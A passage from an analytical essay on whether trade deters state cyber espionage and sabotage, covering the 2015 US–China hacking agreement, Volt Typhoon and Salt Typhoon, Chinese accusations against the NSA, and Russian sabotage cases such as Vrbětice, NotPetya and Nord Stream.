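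American pressure and Xi's reforms probably both contributed. The threat of sanctions best explains why China sent a delegation in September 2015 and made a public promise. It explains much less of the fall in hacking, because most of that decline had already happened by then.

### Disagreement over compliance in 2018

At first, the agreement seemed to be working as diplomacy. Officials held their first meeting in December 2015 and two more in 2016, and by August 2016 the Chinese side reported that the hotline was running. The Trump administration continued the dialogue in October 2017. But by then it had also opened an investigation of Chinese technology practices under Section 301 of American trade law, which allows the president to respond to unfair practices with tariffs.

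In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published its findings that China had conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks, giving the Chinese government access to trade secrets, technical data, negotiating positions and internal communications. Morrison records that in November the FBI director, Christopher Wray, said no country posed a broader or more severe threat to American ideas, innovation and economic security, though that judgement covers more than hacking. FireEye had taken a more favourable view in a 2017 article in The Cipher Brief. It accepted that some American companies were still losing intellectual property to Chinese theft, but saw the agreement as evidence that countries with common goals can reach enforceable arrangements.

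U.S. officials also differed on whether China was keeping the agreement. The Trade Representative had already declared it broken by July 2018. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that the State Department was still "monitoring" China's adherence that month and considering further dialogue. In August an American intelligence official, Michael Moss, told the Senate that Chinese cyber activity continued, but at volumes "significantly lower" than before the 2015 commitments.

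These statements conflict less than they seem to. If thefts had fallen from 60 a year to 15, one official could truthfully say that China was still stealing, and another that it was stealing far less. The officials also applied different standards. A single deliberate theft for a Chinese company would violate the promise, but a diplomat judging whether the agreement was worth keeping would care more about the total. The Trade Representative's list also included things that the promise may not have covered. China could read a company's messages to American trade officials to prepare for government negotiations, without passing anything to a competitor. By 2017, FireEye had seen Chinese hackers monitor such messages.

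Other figures from that year are more limited evidence. The security company CrowdStrike called China the most prolific state hacker in the first half of 2018, but a country can rank first while hacking much less than it used to. The Justice Department linked China to more than 90 percent of its economic espionage cases from 2011 to 2018, but that period includes more than four years before the promise, and economic espionage need not involve hacking.

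Moss's statement probably carries the most weight. Intelligence agencies see much that a private company cannot, and Moss was speaking almost three years after the agreement, when many of the break-ins that FireEye could have missed in 2016 would have come to light. But the statement is one sentence from one official, and, as Morrison noted, the government had published no statistics on Chinese theft of trade secrets. Outsiders therefore could not check how large the reduction was or how much of it concerned commercial theft.

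### Trade as leverage

Trade did not prevent the theft. Mandiant traced APT1's campaign back to 2006, and the theft continued as commerce grew. At the news conference in September 2015, Obama said American exports to China had nearly doubled since he took office in 2009. If economic ties alone restrained this kind of hacking, it should have become rarer in those years, but American officials thought it was becoming more aggressive.

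Close ties even made some kinds of theft easier. The 2011 intelligence report warned that employing Chinese experts in American facilities, and moving American research to China, would create more opportunities to collect sensitive information. Close ties also discouraged victims from complaining. According to the Trade Representative's 2012 report, foreign companies in China hesitated to speak openly about pressure to hand over technology, or to be seen working with their governments, because they feared retaliation from Chinese officials.

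In terms of the theory section's condition, the ties (T) had been valuable all along, and since Mandiant's report China already could not count on staying unidentified (a). In 2015, the chance that the victim would retaliate (r) rose. Commercial theft does little direct harm to the thief's economy, so almost all the restraint had to come from fear of retaliation, which China had little reason to expect until 2014.

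The threat was credible partly because it was narrow. Obama said the sanctions were aimed at individuals and organisations, not governments, and freezing a few Chinese companies out of the American financial system would have cost the United States far less than a general break in trade. The reported targets were companies that had benefited from stolen secrets, so the sanctions could also have cancelled the gains from the theft, because a manufacturer that copies an American product profits much less if it can no longer sell to Americans.

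Interdependence let Washington withhold benefits that China wanted, as well as impose penalties. At the summit Xi asked the United States to recognise China as a market economy and to relax export controls on civilian high technology, and the two countries agreed to speed up talks on an investment treaty.

During the same visit, China and the United States also promised not to require companies to hand over technology as a condition of doing business, which allows a rough comparison with the hacking agreement. Morrison lists eight such Chinese commitments to the United States between 2010 and 2016, yet the Trade Representative found that the problem remained unaddressed at the start of 2017. No threat of imminent sanctions accompanied those promises. The comparison suggests that a valuable trading relationship is not enough to make a country keep such a promise. However, requiring companies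 to hand over technology may also have been more useful to China than the hacking was, and harder for Beijing to stop in every province.

The pledges that followed slightly weaken the case that the threat of sanctions mattered. A month later China made a similar agreement with Britain, and in November 2015 the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, adopted almost the same words at its summit in Antalya. China accepted the principle both times without facing a comparable public threat of sanctions. Perhaps Xi gave up nothing more by repeating it once he had conceded it to Obama. Burke argues that the United States could not have obtained the wider commitment without first settling with China, which by some estimates accounted for more than half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage. But China may also have repeated the pledge so readily because it did not expect the pledge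 to constrain it much.

The leverage was hard to maintain. The Brookings commentary predicted that Obama would impose no sanctions on China before leaving office. If Chinese officials thought the same, the threat lost much of its force once Xi had flown home. The Section 301 investigation then created the opposite problem, because hacking was only one of its four complaints. The others were pressure to transfer technology, discriminatory licensing rules and purchases of American companies to obtain their know-how. A Chinese government that stopped all commercial hacking could still have expected tariffs over the other three. Once the United States imposed tariffs in 2018, China had less left to protect by refraining from hacking.

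Burke considers other reasons why the agreement weakened. Xi may have seen it as a personal understanding that ended when Obama left office. The Trump administration also began to treat economic security as part of national security, which made it easier for China to justify stealing almost any advanced technology on security grounds. The accusations continued after 2018, when the economic relationship was deteriorating.

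### Would a similar threat work against sabotage?

The agreement offers no before-and-after comparison for sabotage, because it did not mention sabotage and FireEye counted network intrusions without separating out those that caused deliberate damage. The later episodes FireEye described involved spying, stolen passwords and hidden access. China may have refrained from sabotaging American companies because it feared losing trade, or because it could keep stealing from them only while they stayed in business.

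The threat of sanctions could plausibly work even better against sabotage than against commercial hacking. In 2015 the prospect of limited sanctions brought a senior Chinese delegation to Washington over a practice that American companies had put up with for years. Secretly destroying a major company's work would be a graver provocation, so an American president could more easily justify a harsh response. The April 2015 order already allowed the government to freeze the property of those responsible for some attacks of this kind.

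That argument assumes that the victim knows it has been attacked and by whom. There were so many commercial thefts that investigators could compare the attackers' tools, working hours and targets across cases. A single act of sabotage would give them only one case to work from, and only if somebody recognised the damage as deliberate.

The narrow sanctions threatened in 2015 would also be less suitable for sabotage. They were aimed at companies that profited from stolen secrets, which usually have products to sell and foreign customers to lose. Sabotage meant to slow a rival government's project may leave no such company to sanction. The United States could sanction the intelligence service responsible, but that service probably has little business in America. To do serious economic harm, Washington would have to penalise companies that had no part in the attack or restrict trade more generally,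 and either would hurt the American economy more than narrow sanctions would.

China could also stop commercial hacking without losing much, because it could still recruit employees, buy foreign companies, do its own research or steal the same designs for military reasons. A government that sabotages a rival because it fears falling permanently behind may have no comparable substitute, so the same economic threat would have to outweigh a much larger benefit from sabotage.

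The United States gave up nothing in 2015. It spied on foreign companies, but its stated policy was not to pass what it learned to American competitors, so it could promise not to steal for commercial advantage without changing its behaviour. A mutual promise not to sabotage each other's projects, however, would require a real concession from Washington. Stuxnet is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, and American presidents have wanted to keep such operations available against other countries' weapons programmes. China would have its own reasons to doubt that Washington was keeping such a promise.

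## The record of US–China cyber operations since 2018

The most serious American accusations against China since 2018 are that it has gained access to power, water and transport systems so that it could disrupt them later. The 2015 agreement did not cover this activity. China has made similar accusations against the United States but has published less evidence.

### Theft and spying

Chinese hacking of American companies continued but became harder to trace. SC Media's *Eight years since the Obama-Xi agreement, Chinese hacking is worse than ever* (2023) cites analysts at Google's Mandiant, who said that before 2015 the hackers broke into businesses fairly indiscriminately. By 2023 they were choosing defence contractors, telecommunications firms and technology companies, many of which run computer systems for thousands of clients. They hid in firewalls and similar devices, where ordinary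 security software does not run. Researchers had once traced attacks to particular towns with Chinese military hacking offices, but the hackers now sent their traffic through other people's home routers. This lowered the probability of attribution (*a* in the theory section).

American prosecutors still identified some of the alleged hackers. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officials and employees of a company called i-Soon, and said they had hacked on the orders of Chinese ministries. In August 2026 the department seized internet domains used by a group called QTFY. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, reports that QTFY works for a private company in Nanjing whose customers include the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Its targets since 2018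 have included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* (2026) called the campaign "classic espionage" but also worried about intellectual property, because the alleged targets included national laboratories and defence contractors. Neither case establishes that a Chinese company received stolen designs, which is what the 2015 promise was about.

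The largest known spying operation is Salt Typhoon, a campaign against telephone and internet companies. According to *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, an essay from Stanford's CISAC, the hackers copied conversations and gained the ability to track American intelligence officers and police across the country. Two years later, the United States still could not confidently say it had removed them, according to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*. Salt Typhoon is easy to confuse with Volt Typhoon, the group that entered power and water companies, because Microsoft puts "Typhoon" in the names of all Chinese state groups. Unlike Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon needs the networks it entered to keep working so that it can listen to calls.

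### What investigators found in power and water networks

*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that, from mid-2021, the hacking group Volt Typhoon entered organisations on the American mainland and in Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. When Microsoft publicly described the group in May 2023, it had only medium confidence that the hackers wanted the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

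Nine months later the American agencies were more certain. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, stated with "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services. The agencies had confirmed break-ins mainly at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept access to some of these organisations for at least five years, so the oldest break-ins date from early 2019 or before.

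In the typical break-in the advisory describes, the hackers first study the organisation and the people who run its network, then get in through a flaw in a firewall, router or remote-access system. They obtain an administrator's password and use it to reach the server that manages everyone's accounts. From there they copy the account database and try to crack its scrambled passwords on their own machines. They then explore the network with tools already installed on the victim's computers, and rarely leave malware for a scanner to find. They also delete selected logs, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours.

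The hackers' behaviour once they had access is the main evidence that they were not ordinary spies. They did very little, returning over months or years mostly to update their stolen passwords. At one organisation they probably copied the account database from three servers over four years, and at another they copied it twice in nine months. They also looked for routes from the office network to the separate equipment that operates pumps, valves and switches. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies warned that such access could let them interfere with cooling in server rooms or with energy and water controls.

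The choice of victims supports the same conclusion. A small water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign government, and some of the victims were small organisations that served larger ones or important locations.

One part of the agencies' argument has weakened. They cited industry reports that the hackers took no data except passwords, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the security company Dragos has since found Volt Typhoon stealing maps of infrastructure, network diagrams and operating instructions. This material is more useful for planning an attack than for running a competing business. Dragos also found that during 2025 the hackers went beyond collecting data and began interacting directly with devices connected to control networks. Both findings fit preparation for disruption at least as well as the reported lack of data theft did.

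The agencies expected disruption "in the event of a major crisis or conflict". A government can prepare for a war it hopes to avoid, so these preparations do not mean that China had decided to attack.

### Disruption and rebuilding

Chinese groups hide where their traffic comes from by using botnets, networks of hijacked home routers, cameras and other devices. A joint advisory of April 2026, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026), calls such networks a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way" to connect across the internet. Volt Typhoon used the KV botnet, which was active by February 2022. The US government disrupted it in December 2023. Another group, Flax Typhoon, conducted espionage through Raptor Train, a botnet that operated from May 2020 until September 2024.

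Researchers reported in October 2026 that Volt Typhoon had soon recovered from the disruption of the KV botnet by quietly building a replacement. *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* (Loupia, 2026) describes hijacked routers in several countries that had relayed the group's traffic to American telecommunications operators and military contractors since late 2023. Each chain of relays lasted only a few hours. Sources told DiMolfetta that the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities (*China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, 2026). A sister network called JDY, which searches for vulnerable systems, had grown to 1,500 devices by June 2026.

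### What China denied and reportedly conceded

China usually attributed the break-ins to a criminal group or called the American claims exaggerated. Its officials reportedly responded differently at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva with the outgoing Biden administration. Paganini (2025) reports in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, indicated that the hacking resulted from American military support for Taiwan.

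The Wall Street Journal first reported the story in April 2025, relying on unnamed people familiar with the meeting, and the other accounts repeat its reporting. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a passage that describes the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. According to The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks*, a former official also understood them as a warning about Taiwan.

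If the Americans understood Wang correctly, China privately conceded a role that was already apparent but never acknowledged it publicly, much like Britain's role in Yemen. The concession would also have given the footholds a use in peacetime. China could use the access the Americans had found to make them wonder what else was there, while access they didn't know about could not frighten them. Wang reportedly connected the hacking with Taiwan, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he mentioned trade.

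### China's accusations against the United States

In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates China's standard time and supplies it to communications, finance, power, transport and defence. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry said the NSA had stolen information from staff members' phones in 2022 through flaws in a foreign brand's messaging service. It said the agency had then used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's internal networks in 2023 and 2024, and had tried to get into a key timing system.

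The ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in its post. CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025), a Chinese state media report, calls the evidence conclusive. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Foreign Ministry was describing the operation as "pre-positioning for large-scale sabotage" and complaining that Washington had never responded.

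The argument that persuaded American agencies about Volt Typhoon also applies to the Chinese time service, which is an odd place to look for secrets and whose signal, if wrong, could cause trouble in many industries at once. But the service also supports the Chinese military, so it may interest spies more than a small water company would. The accusation against the NSA is plausible, since the agency certainly has the ability and American planners have the same reasons as Chinese ones to prepare for a war. Outsiders can check less of it than of the American accusation, however. The American advisory lists commands, file names and a specific software flaw that network owners can look for on their own machines, although these details are better evidence of the hackers' methods than of who employed them.

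*China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026) lists further accusations. The Chinese security company 360 says that in 2025 it detected several major attacks by North American groups on energy, telecommunications and transport operators. A government centre counted more than 270,000 foreign cyberattacks on the information systems of the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin, and 360 says its analysis of them led to an NSA unit. Most of the attacks counted were probably automated probes. An unnamed expert says that a group called NightEagle stole email from one organisation for nearly a year, and that another group entered government offices through their contractors. Most of these accusations concern spying. The article appeared in a state newspaper the day after the American announcement about QTFY, and it gives no technical details that would let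 a reader judge who was responsible.

### Did intrusions rise as trade weakened?

American trade with China fell after the 2018 tariffs, recovered to a record in 2022 and then fell again. The table lists the known operations alongside these changes.

| Period | Economic relations | Known or alleged operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Tariffs; trade falls | QTFY at work; oldest known Volt Typhoon footholds |
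| 2020–2022 | Trade recovers to a record | Raptor Train begins; Volt Typhoon enters Guam; alleged NSA theft from the time centre's staff |
| 2023–2024 | Trade below its 2022 peak | Volt Typhoon's replacement network begins; alleged NSA attack on the time centre; Salt Typhoon intrusions |
| 2025–2026 | Dispute over export controls, then a truce in October 2025 | Volt Typhoon reaches control devices; its replacement network stays in use |

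The operations do not follow trade closely. Volt Typhoon expanded while trade was recovering, and the 2025 truce did not end its activity. But current trade may be the wrong measure. If Copeland is right that leaders respond to the trade they expect, the 2018 tariffs could have convinced Beijing that trade would shrink and led it to start preparing before most of the trade had gone.

The US–China record alone is not enough to determine whether trade deters sabotage. Between 2018 and 2026 the two governments became more hostile over Taiwan, China's hackers became more skilled, and American investigators began looking harder for them. Any of these changes would increase the number of known intrusions even if trade had no effect. Hacking also affects trade, because a government that finds foreign hackers in its telephone network has a reason to restrict the other country's telecommunications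 companies. Separating these influences would require evidence from other pairs of countries in which trade fell without a military dispute, or a dispute worsened without a fall in trade. The dates of operations are also unreliable, because an operation can run for years before anyone finds it.

Trade's effect on the victim's response is easier to see. In October 2025 the United States agreed to delay by a year a rule extending trade restrictions to many more Chinese companies, while China postponed new controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. By December the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to avoid endangering this trade truce, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*. The Standard's *US China trade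 detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reports that, before a presidential meeting planned for April 2026, officials also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in data centres.

Interdependence protected the attacker here, which is the problem the theory section raised. The United States knew who was responsible, so *a* was high, but it also had trade to lose, so the probability of an economic response (*r*) was low. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, had warned in November that silence could give Xi "a free pass". But sanctions are only one possible response. In Axios's *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025), Matt Pearl of CSIS said that indictments, visa restrictions and cyberattacks remained available, and that earlier administrations had also softened their stance during trade talks. The seizure of QTFY's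 domains the following August was a response of this kind, which put less trade at risk than sanctions would. An attack that cut off a city's water would be much harder to overlook than spying, so the administration's restraint over Salt Typhoon is only a rough guide to how it would respond to sabotage.

### Why there has been no known destructive attack

As of December 2026, neither country has publicly shown that the other carried out a destructive cyberattack on its civilian infrastructure. Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (April 2025) noted that the hackers had so far caused no disruption. Later American reports describe spying and deeper access, and the Chinese accusations above do not mention an outage or physical damage.

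The difficulty of the targets does not explain China's restraint. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and many poorly defended. After Iranian hackers attacked water utilities in 2026, the US government's advice included turning on passwords and taking vulnerable devices off the open internet. Iran trades little with the United States and was already in conflict with it. The Council on Foreign Relations reported in March 2026 that American cyber forces were supporting military operations in Iran. Iran therefore had little trade to lose and less reason to fear escalation, so its attacks cannot show whether trade or the risk of escalation restrains China.

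Serious damage to American ports would delay Chinese exports, and China would lose customers in a long blackout, as Nye pointed out. The direct loss varies greatly with the target, however. In the CISA advisory, Canada's cyber agency judged the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure to be lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but expected an American outage to affect Canada because the two countries' systems are connected. China isn't connected to the American grid, and it would lose almost nothing if one small water utility failed. If fear of direct loss were the main restraint, one would expect China to spare the ports and occasionally damage small utilities. As far as is publicly known, it has damaged neither. Fear of reprisals could still deter China from damaging the utilities, but its experience with Salt Typhoon gave it less reason to expect economic reprisals.

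Fear of military escalation explains why the United States and China would spy and prepare for attacks but stop short of damage. The United States might treat an attack that killed people or cut off a military base as an act of war. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and if the Chinese accusations are true, each also has some ability to disrupt the other's infrastructure. Fear of escalation explains less well why there has been no minor sabotage, such as disabling a pump for an afternoon, which would be unlikely to start a war.

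China may be saving its access for a war, because using a foothold reveals it. If China disrupted one utility today, American investigators would learn its methods and look for the same signs elsewhere. If it had access to 100 utilities and attacking one led investigators to 40 others, it would lose 41 footholds for a brief disruption that served little purpose in peacetime. In a conflict over Taiwan, the same disruption might delay American forces when days mattered. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented operations played Beijing. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. The exercise illustrates the logic, but it is not independent evidence of China's plans, because the agent learned from the same record that American analysts use.

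Volt Typhoon refreshes its passwords and does little else, which fits this explanation best. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report, Ferren, Segal and Doshi similarly conclude that China wants leverage in peacetime and the ability to "wreak havoc during a conflict". They also conclude that American attempts at deterrence have not changed its behaviour. That is true of the intrusions, but the intrusions alone don't show whether deterrence has prevented damage.

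Some sabotage may have gone unrecognised, since intruders who stayed hidden for five years could have caused a fault that engineers blamed on old equipment. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, said in a statement published by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) that what her teams had found was "likely the tip of the iceberg". But a major blackout would prompt an investigation, and hackers who want to keep their access have little reason to cause minor faults. Unrecognised sabotage is more likely in a research programme, where a wrong result can pass for an honest failure, than in a public utility, whose customers complain when the service stops.

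The desire to save access for later use and the fear of starting a war early explain most of what investigators have seen. Economic ties may add to the restraint, but they aren't needed to explain anything in this record. Different observations would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Economic ties | Small, deniable damage becomes more common as trade falls, while military relations stay the same |
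| Fear of escalation | States cause damage too minor to risk war, but avoid anything larger even after trade has collapsed |
| Saving the access | Hackers cause damage through footholds they know they are about to lose |
| Unrecognised sabotage | Engineers re-examine old failures and find tampering |

Two events since 2023 offer partial evidence about why China has refrained from sabotage. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon knew from May 2023 that investigators were hunting for it, and CISA's teams later removed it from several networks. If the hackers had held back only to preserve their access, they might have used some footholds before losing them, but no such damage is publicly known. This test is imperfect because they may not have known which footholds investigators had found, and an attack would have intensified the search for the rest. The 2025 trade dispute was a partial test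 of whether economic ties restrain China. It produced no known destructive attack, but both governments still hoped for a deal and reached one within the year, so it doesn't show what China would do if it had no economic ties left to protect.

Investigators could re-examine old failures without waiting for another crisis. This would be most useful where operators kept independent records of what their equipment did, because Volt Typhoon deletes logs and an outage caused by a stolen password can look much like an employee's mistake.

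## Cases of sabotage and covert intervention between trading states

No destructive attack between the US and China has been publicly proven, so cases of destruction have to come from elsewhere. Europe is the most useful place to look because its trade with Russia was large until 2022 and then collapsed. Goods trade between the European Union and Russia fell from almost €260 billion in 2021 to less than €70 billion in 2024.

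### The Vrbětice explosions

On 16 October 2014 an explosion at an ammunition depot near the Czech village of Vrbětice killed two workers, and another followed in December. Investigators at first suspected careless handling. In April 2021 the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, announced strong evidence against Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. CSIS's *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West* links the same unit to the 2018 poisoning of the former GRU officer Sergei Skripal in Britain, and says it was probably behind the 2015 poisoning of Emilian Gebrev, a Bulgarian arms dealer who had stored weapons at Vrbětice. Russia denied any role in the explosions.

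EU trade with Russia was about €285 billion in 2014, so even a very large trading relationship did not prevent sabotage on EU territory. But the relationship was already deteriorating. That summer the EU had imposed sanctions on Russian banks and oil companies over Ukraine, and Russia had banned most European food. Czech officials also thought the bombs might have been meant to go off after Gebrev's shipment left the depot. If so, the GRU accepted a risk of damage in the Czech Republic but did not intend to harm the country or its economy.

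The economic response was small. The government expelled 18 Russian embassy staff and barred Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, from bidding for a reactor worth about €6 billion. If Rosatom had a one-in-three chance of winning and would have made a 10 percent profit, its expected loss was about €200 million, less than a thousandth of a year's trade between Russia and the EU. The EU did not restrict trade over the explosions, and Russia finished building the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline to Germany that September.

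### Russian sabotage after the break in trade

European governments have linked Russia to a growing number of fires, explosions and cut cables since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A CSIS database of destructive attacks and plots from January 2022 to March 2025 shows 12 attacks in 2023, four times as many as the year before, and 34 in 2024, according to Meduza's *There has to be a cost* (2025). CSIS's *Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* describes the data as covering physical attacks with weapons such as explosives, firearms and ships' anchors, but about 8 percent of the cases involve using migrants to put pressure on a neighbour, which is not sabotage. bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026) reports that a separate count by the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies almost quadrupled between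 2023 and 2024.

Sabotage followed the collapse of Europe's trade with Russia, which seems consistent with the commercial peace. But the invasion that ended the trade also gave Russia a new motive, because European countries began arming Ukraine. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France. ICCT concludes from this distribution that support for Ukraine is the most important influence on Russia's choice of targets.

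Trade explains this pattern less well. France had the second-highest count even though it remained one of Europe's largest buyers of Russian liquefied gas. Sabotage also fell in 2025, according to S&P Global's *What is the outlook for Russia-directed sabotage in Europe?* (2025), although trade had not recovered. S&P Global expected the decline to be temporary.

Some of that decline may disappear as investigations finish. ICCT's latest update added 41 incidents, of which 29 had happened before the second half of 2025, including 20 in 2024. Many cases become public only when an investigation ends or new evidence points clearly to the Kremlin. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT lists only 15 incidents in Germany over four years. ACLED, which collects conflict data, uses a looser rule. It tags events as "suspected Russian activity" but lists the perpetrators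 as unidentified.

Comparing the years before and after 2022 is harder still. Police now check warehouse fires for Russian involvement, but in 2014 they assumed an arms depot explosion was an accident. The typical incident has also changed. ICCT's list includes pigs' heads left outside mosques and stickers posted around Paris, as well as bombs on Polish railway lines. About 95 percent of the 172 people ICCT has identified had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and nearly all of them acted for money, sometimes only a few hundred euros. Russia can carry out many small attacks with such cheap recruits, so the number of incidents may have risen much faster than the damage.

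Europe now has little trade with Russia left to threaten. Its main sanctions punish the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia could not expect to recover its trade just by ending its sabotage. *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (Edwards and Seidenstein, 2025) reports that European governments have also struggled to agree on a common response. CEPA's *Deterring Russia's Shadow War* (2026) attributes the failure to deter Russian sabotage more to a mismatch between Russia's methods and the West's responses than to ignorance of the threat.

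There is better evidence that Russia fears a military response. CSIS quotes a 2024 Norwegian intelligence assessment that Russia would hide its role in sabotage partly to avoid triggering Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence. That fear would explain why Russia keeps its attacks small and deniable even though it has lost most of its trade with Europe.

### NotPetya and Stuxnet

On 27 June 2017, GRU hackers used an update to M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program, to release destructive software called NotPetya. It scrambled files and demanded a ransom, but paying did not bring the files back. It also spread by itself to other vulnerable machines, including those on the worldwide networks of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the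 total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also hit Russia's state oil company, Rosneft.

Russia and Ukraine traded about $11 billion of goods in 2017, down from about $38 billion in 2013, the year before Russia seized Crimea. When the NotPetya cyberattack hit Ukraine in June 2017, Ukraine blamed Russia within days. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018. The United States sanctioned the GRU and several of its officers the next month, and the EU sanctioned the unit responsible in 2020, but neither the United States nor the EU responded with broad trade restrictions.

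NotPetya spread out of control, as Nye had warned an attack might, and that risk did not deter the GRU. Its hackers may not have foreseen the spread, or they may not have cared, because most of the damage fell on other countries. If Russian companies had suffered 1 percent of the roughly $10 billion in damage, they would have lost about $100 million. Connections between companies made the attack far more destructive without adding much to Russia's losses.

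Russia may have learned from the experience. In 2022 it confined most of its destructive software to Ukrainian networks, although an attack on the Viasat satellite service also cut remote access to thousands of German wind turbines. Fear of drawing NATO into the war would explain this caution at least as well as concern for Russian companies.

Stuxnet is a case of sabotage where there was almost no trade to lose. The United States exchanged only a few hundred million dollars of goods with Iran in 2009, and Israel had no open trade with it. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz, while showing their operators normal readings, and may have destroyed about 1,000 of the machines. Security researchers found it in 2010. Two years later press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed this. Iran had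 almost no trade with either country to cut in return. American prosecutors later accused Iranian hackers of attacks on US banks from late 2011, which many analysts saw as partly retaliation.

The absence of trade fits the theory, but a government that badly wanted to delay an Iranian bomb might have accepted a considerable economic loss. Stuxnet and NotPetya also suggest that trade does not determine how careful a saboteur is. Stuxnet's creators had less trade at stake than Russia had with Ukraine, yet they took much more care to limit the damage. They probably needed to stay hidden for years, whereas NotPetya's effects were bound to be obvious. Iran's imports also made it vulnerable, because its centrifuges ran on controllers made by the German company Siemens.

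### The Nord Stream pipelines

The Nord Stream 1 pipeline carried Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. The Russian state company Gazprom owned 51 percent of the pipeline's operating company, and German, Dutch and French companies owned the rest. On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured the pipeline and damaged Nord Stream 2. The leading suspects are from Ukraine, which had no stake in Nord Stream 1. If they were responsible, the attack is not evidence against the idea that shared ownership deters sabotage by the owners.

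German prosecutors allege that Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, led a group that sailed from Rostock in a yacht hired with forged identity papers. Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026) reports that the group allegedly set off at least four bombs at a depth of 70 to 80 metres. The prosecutors say the group aimed to stop gas deliveries permanently and deprive Russia of money for its war. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has denied that his country was involved, and Russia has accused American and British intelligence agencies of taking part.

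Kuznietsov's trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026 on charges that include causing an explosion and being an accomplice to war crimes. One of his lawyers argued that Russia used the pipelines to exert political and economic pressure, according to AFP's *Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'* (2026). The defence also asked the court to end the trial, saying that Kuznietsov was still a serving soldier and that Ukrainian secrecy law prevented him from speaking. The court refused on 27 October, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream* (2026). In mid-November it heard witnesses on the yacht's route, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nordstream-Prozess* (2026) reported. By 3 December the court had held almost a third of the planned sessions, which run until June 2027, but had set no date for a verdict, according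 to Бойков and Костина's *Следствие подвели* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. A second suspect, arrested in Croatia in August, has applied for asylum there to avoid extradition.

The attack on the Nord Stream pipelines destroyed little current trade, because Russia had stopped deliveries through Nord Stream 1 a month earlier and Nord Stream 2 had never opened. It mainly made trade harder to resume. A third party may therefore attack a shared asset because it ties two other countries together. Bostrom's proposal to sell shares in AI companies to rival powers would have the same weakness, since the shares would not deter a country that held none.

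Germany traded less than €10 billion a year with Ukraine before the war, but it had a much larger political interest in Ukraine's survival. It has pursued the suspects through the courts without imposing economic penalties on Ukraine. If a Ukrainian agency did order the attack, this is another case in which the victim's interest in the relationship protected the attacker.

### The problem of choosing cases

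| Case | Trade between attacker and victim | Delay before public attribution | Economic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vrbětice, 2014 | Russia–EU: about €285 billion | Six and a half years | Rosatom barred from one tender |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia–Ukraine: about $11 billion | Days for Ukraine; under eight months for its allies | Sanctions on the GRU and its officers |
| Russian campaign since 2022 | Russia–EU: from almost €260 billion (2021) to under €70 billion (2024) | Often months or years | Trade already restricted over the invasion |
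| Nord Stream, 2022 (alleged) | Ukraine–Germany: under €10 billion | Trial after four years; Germany has not formally blamed a government | None against Ukraine |
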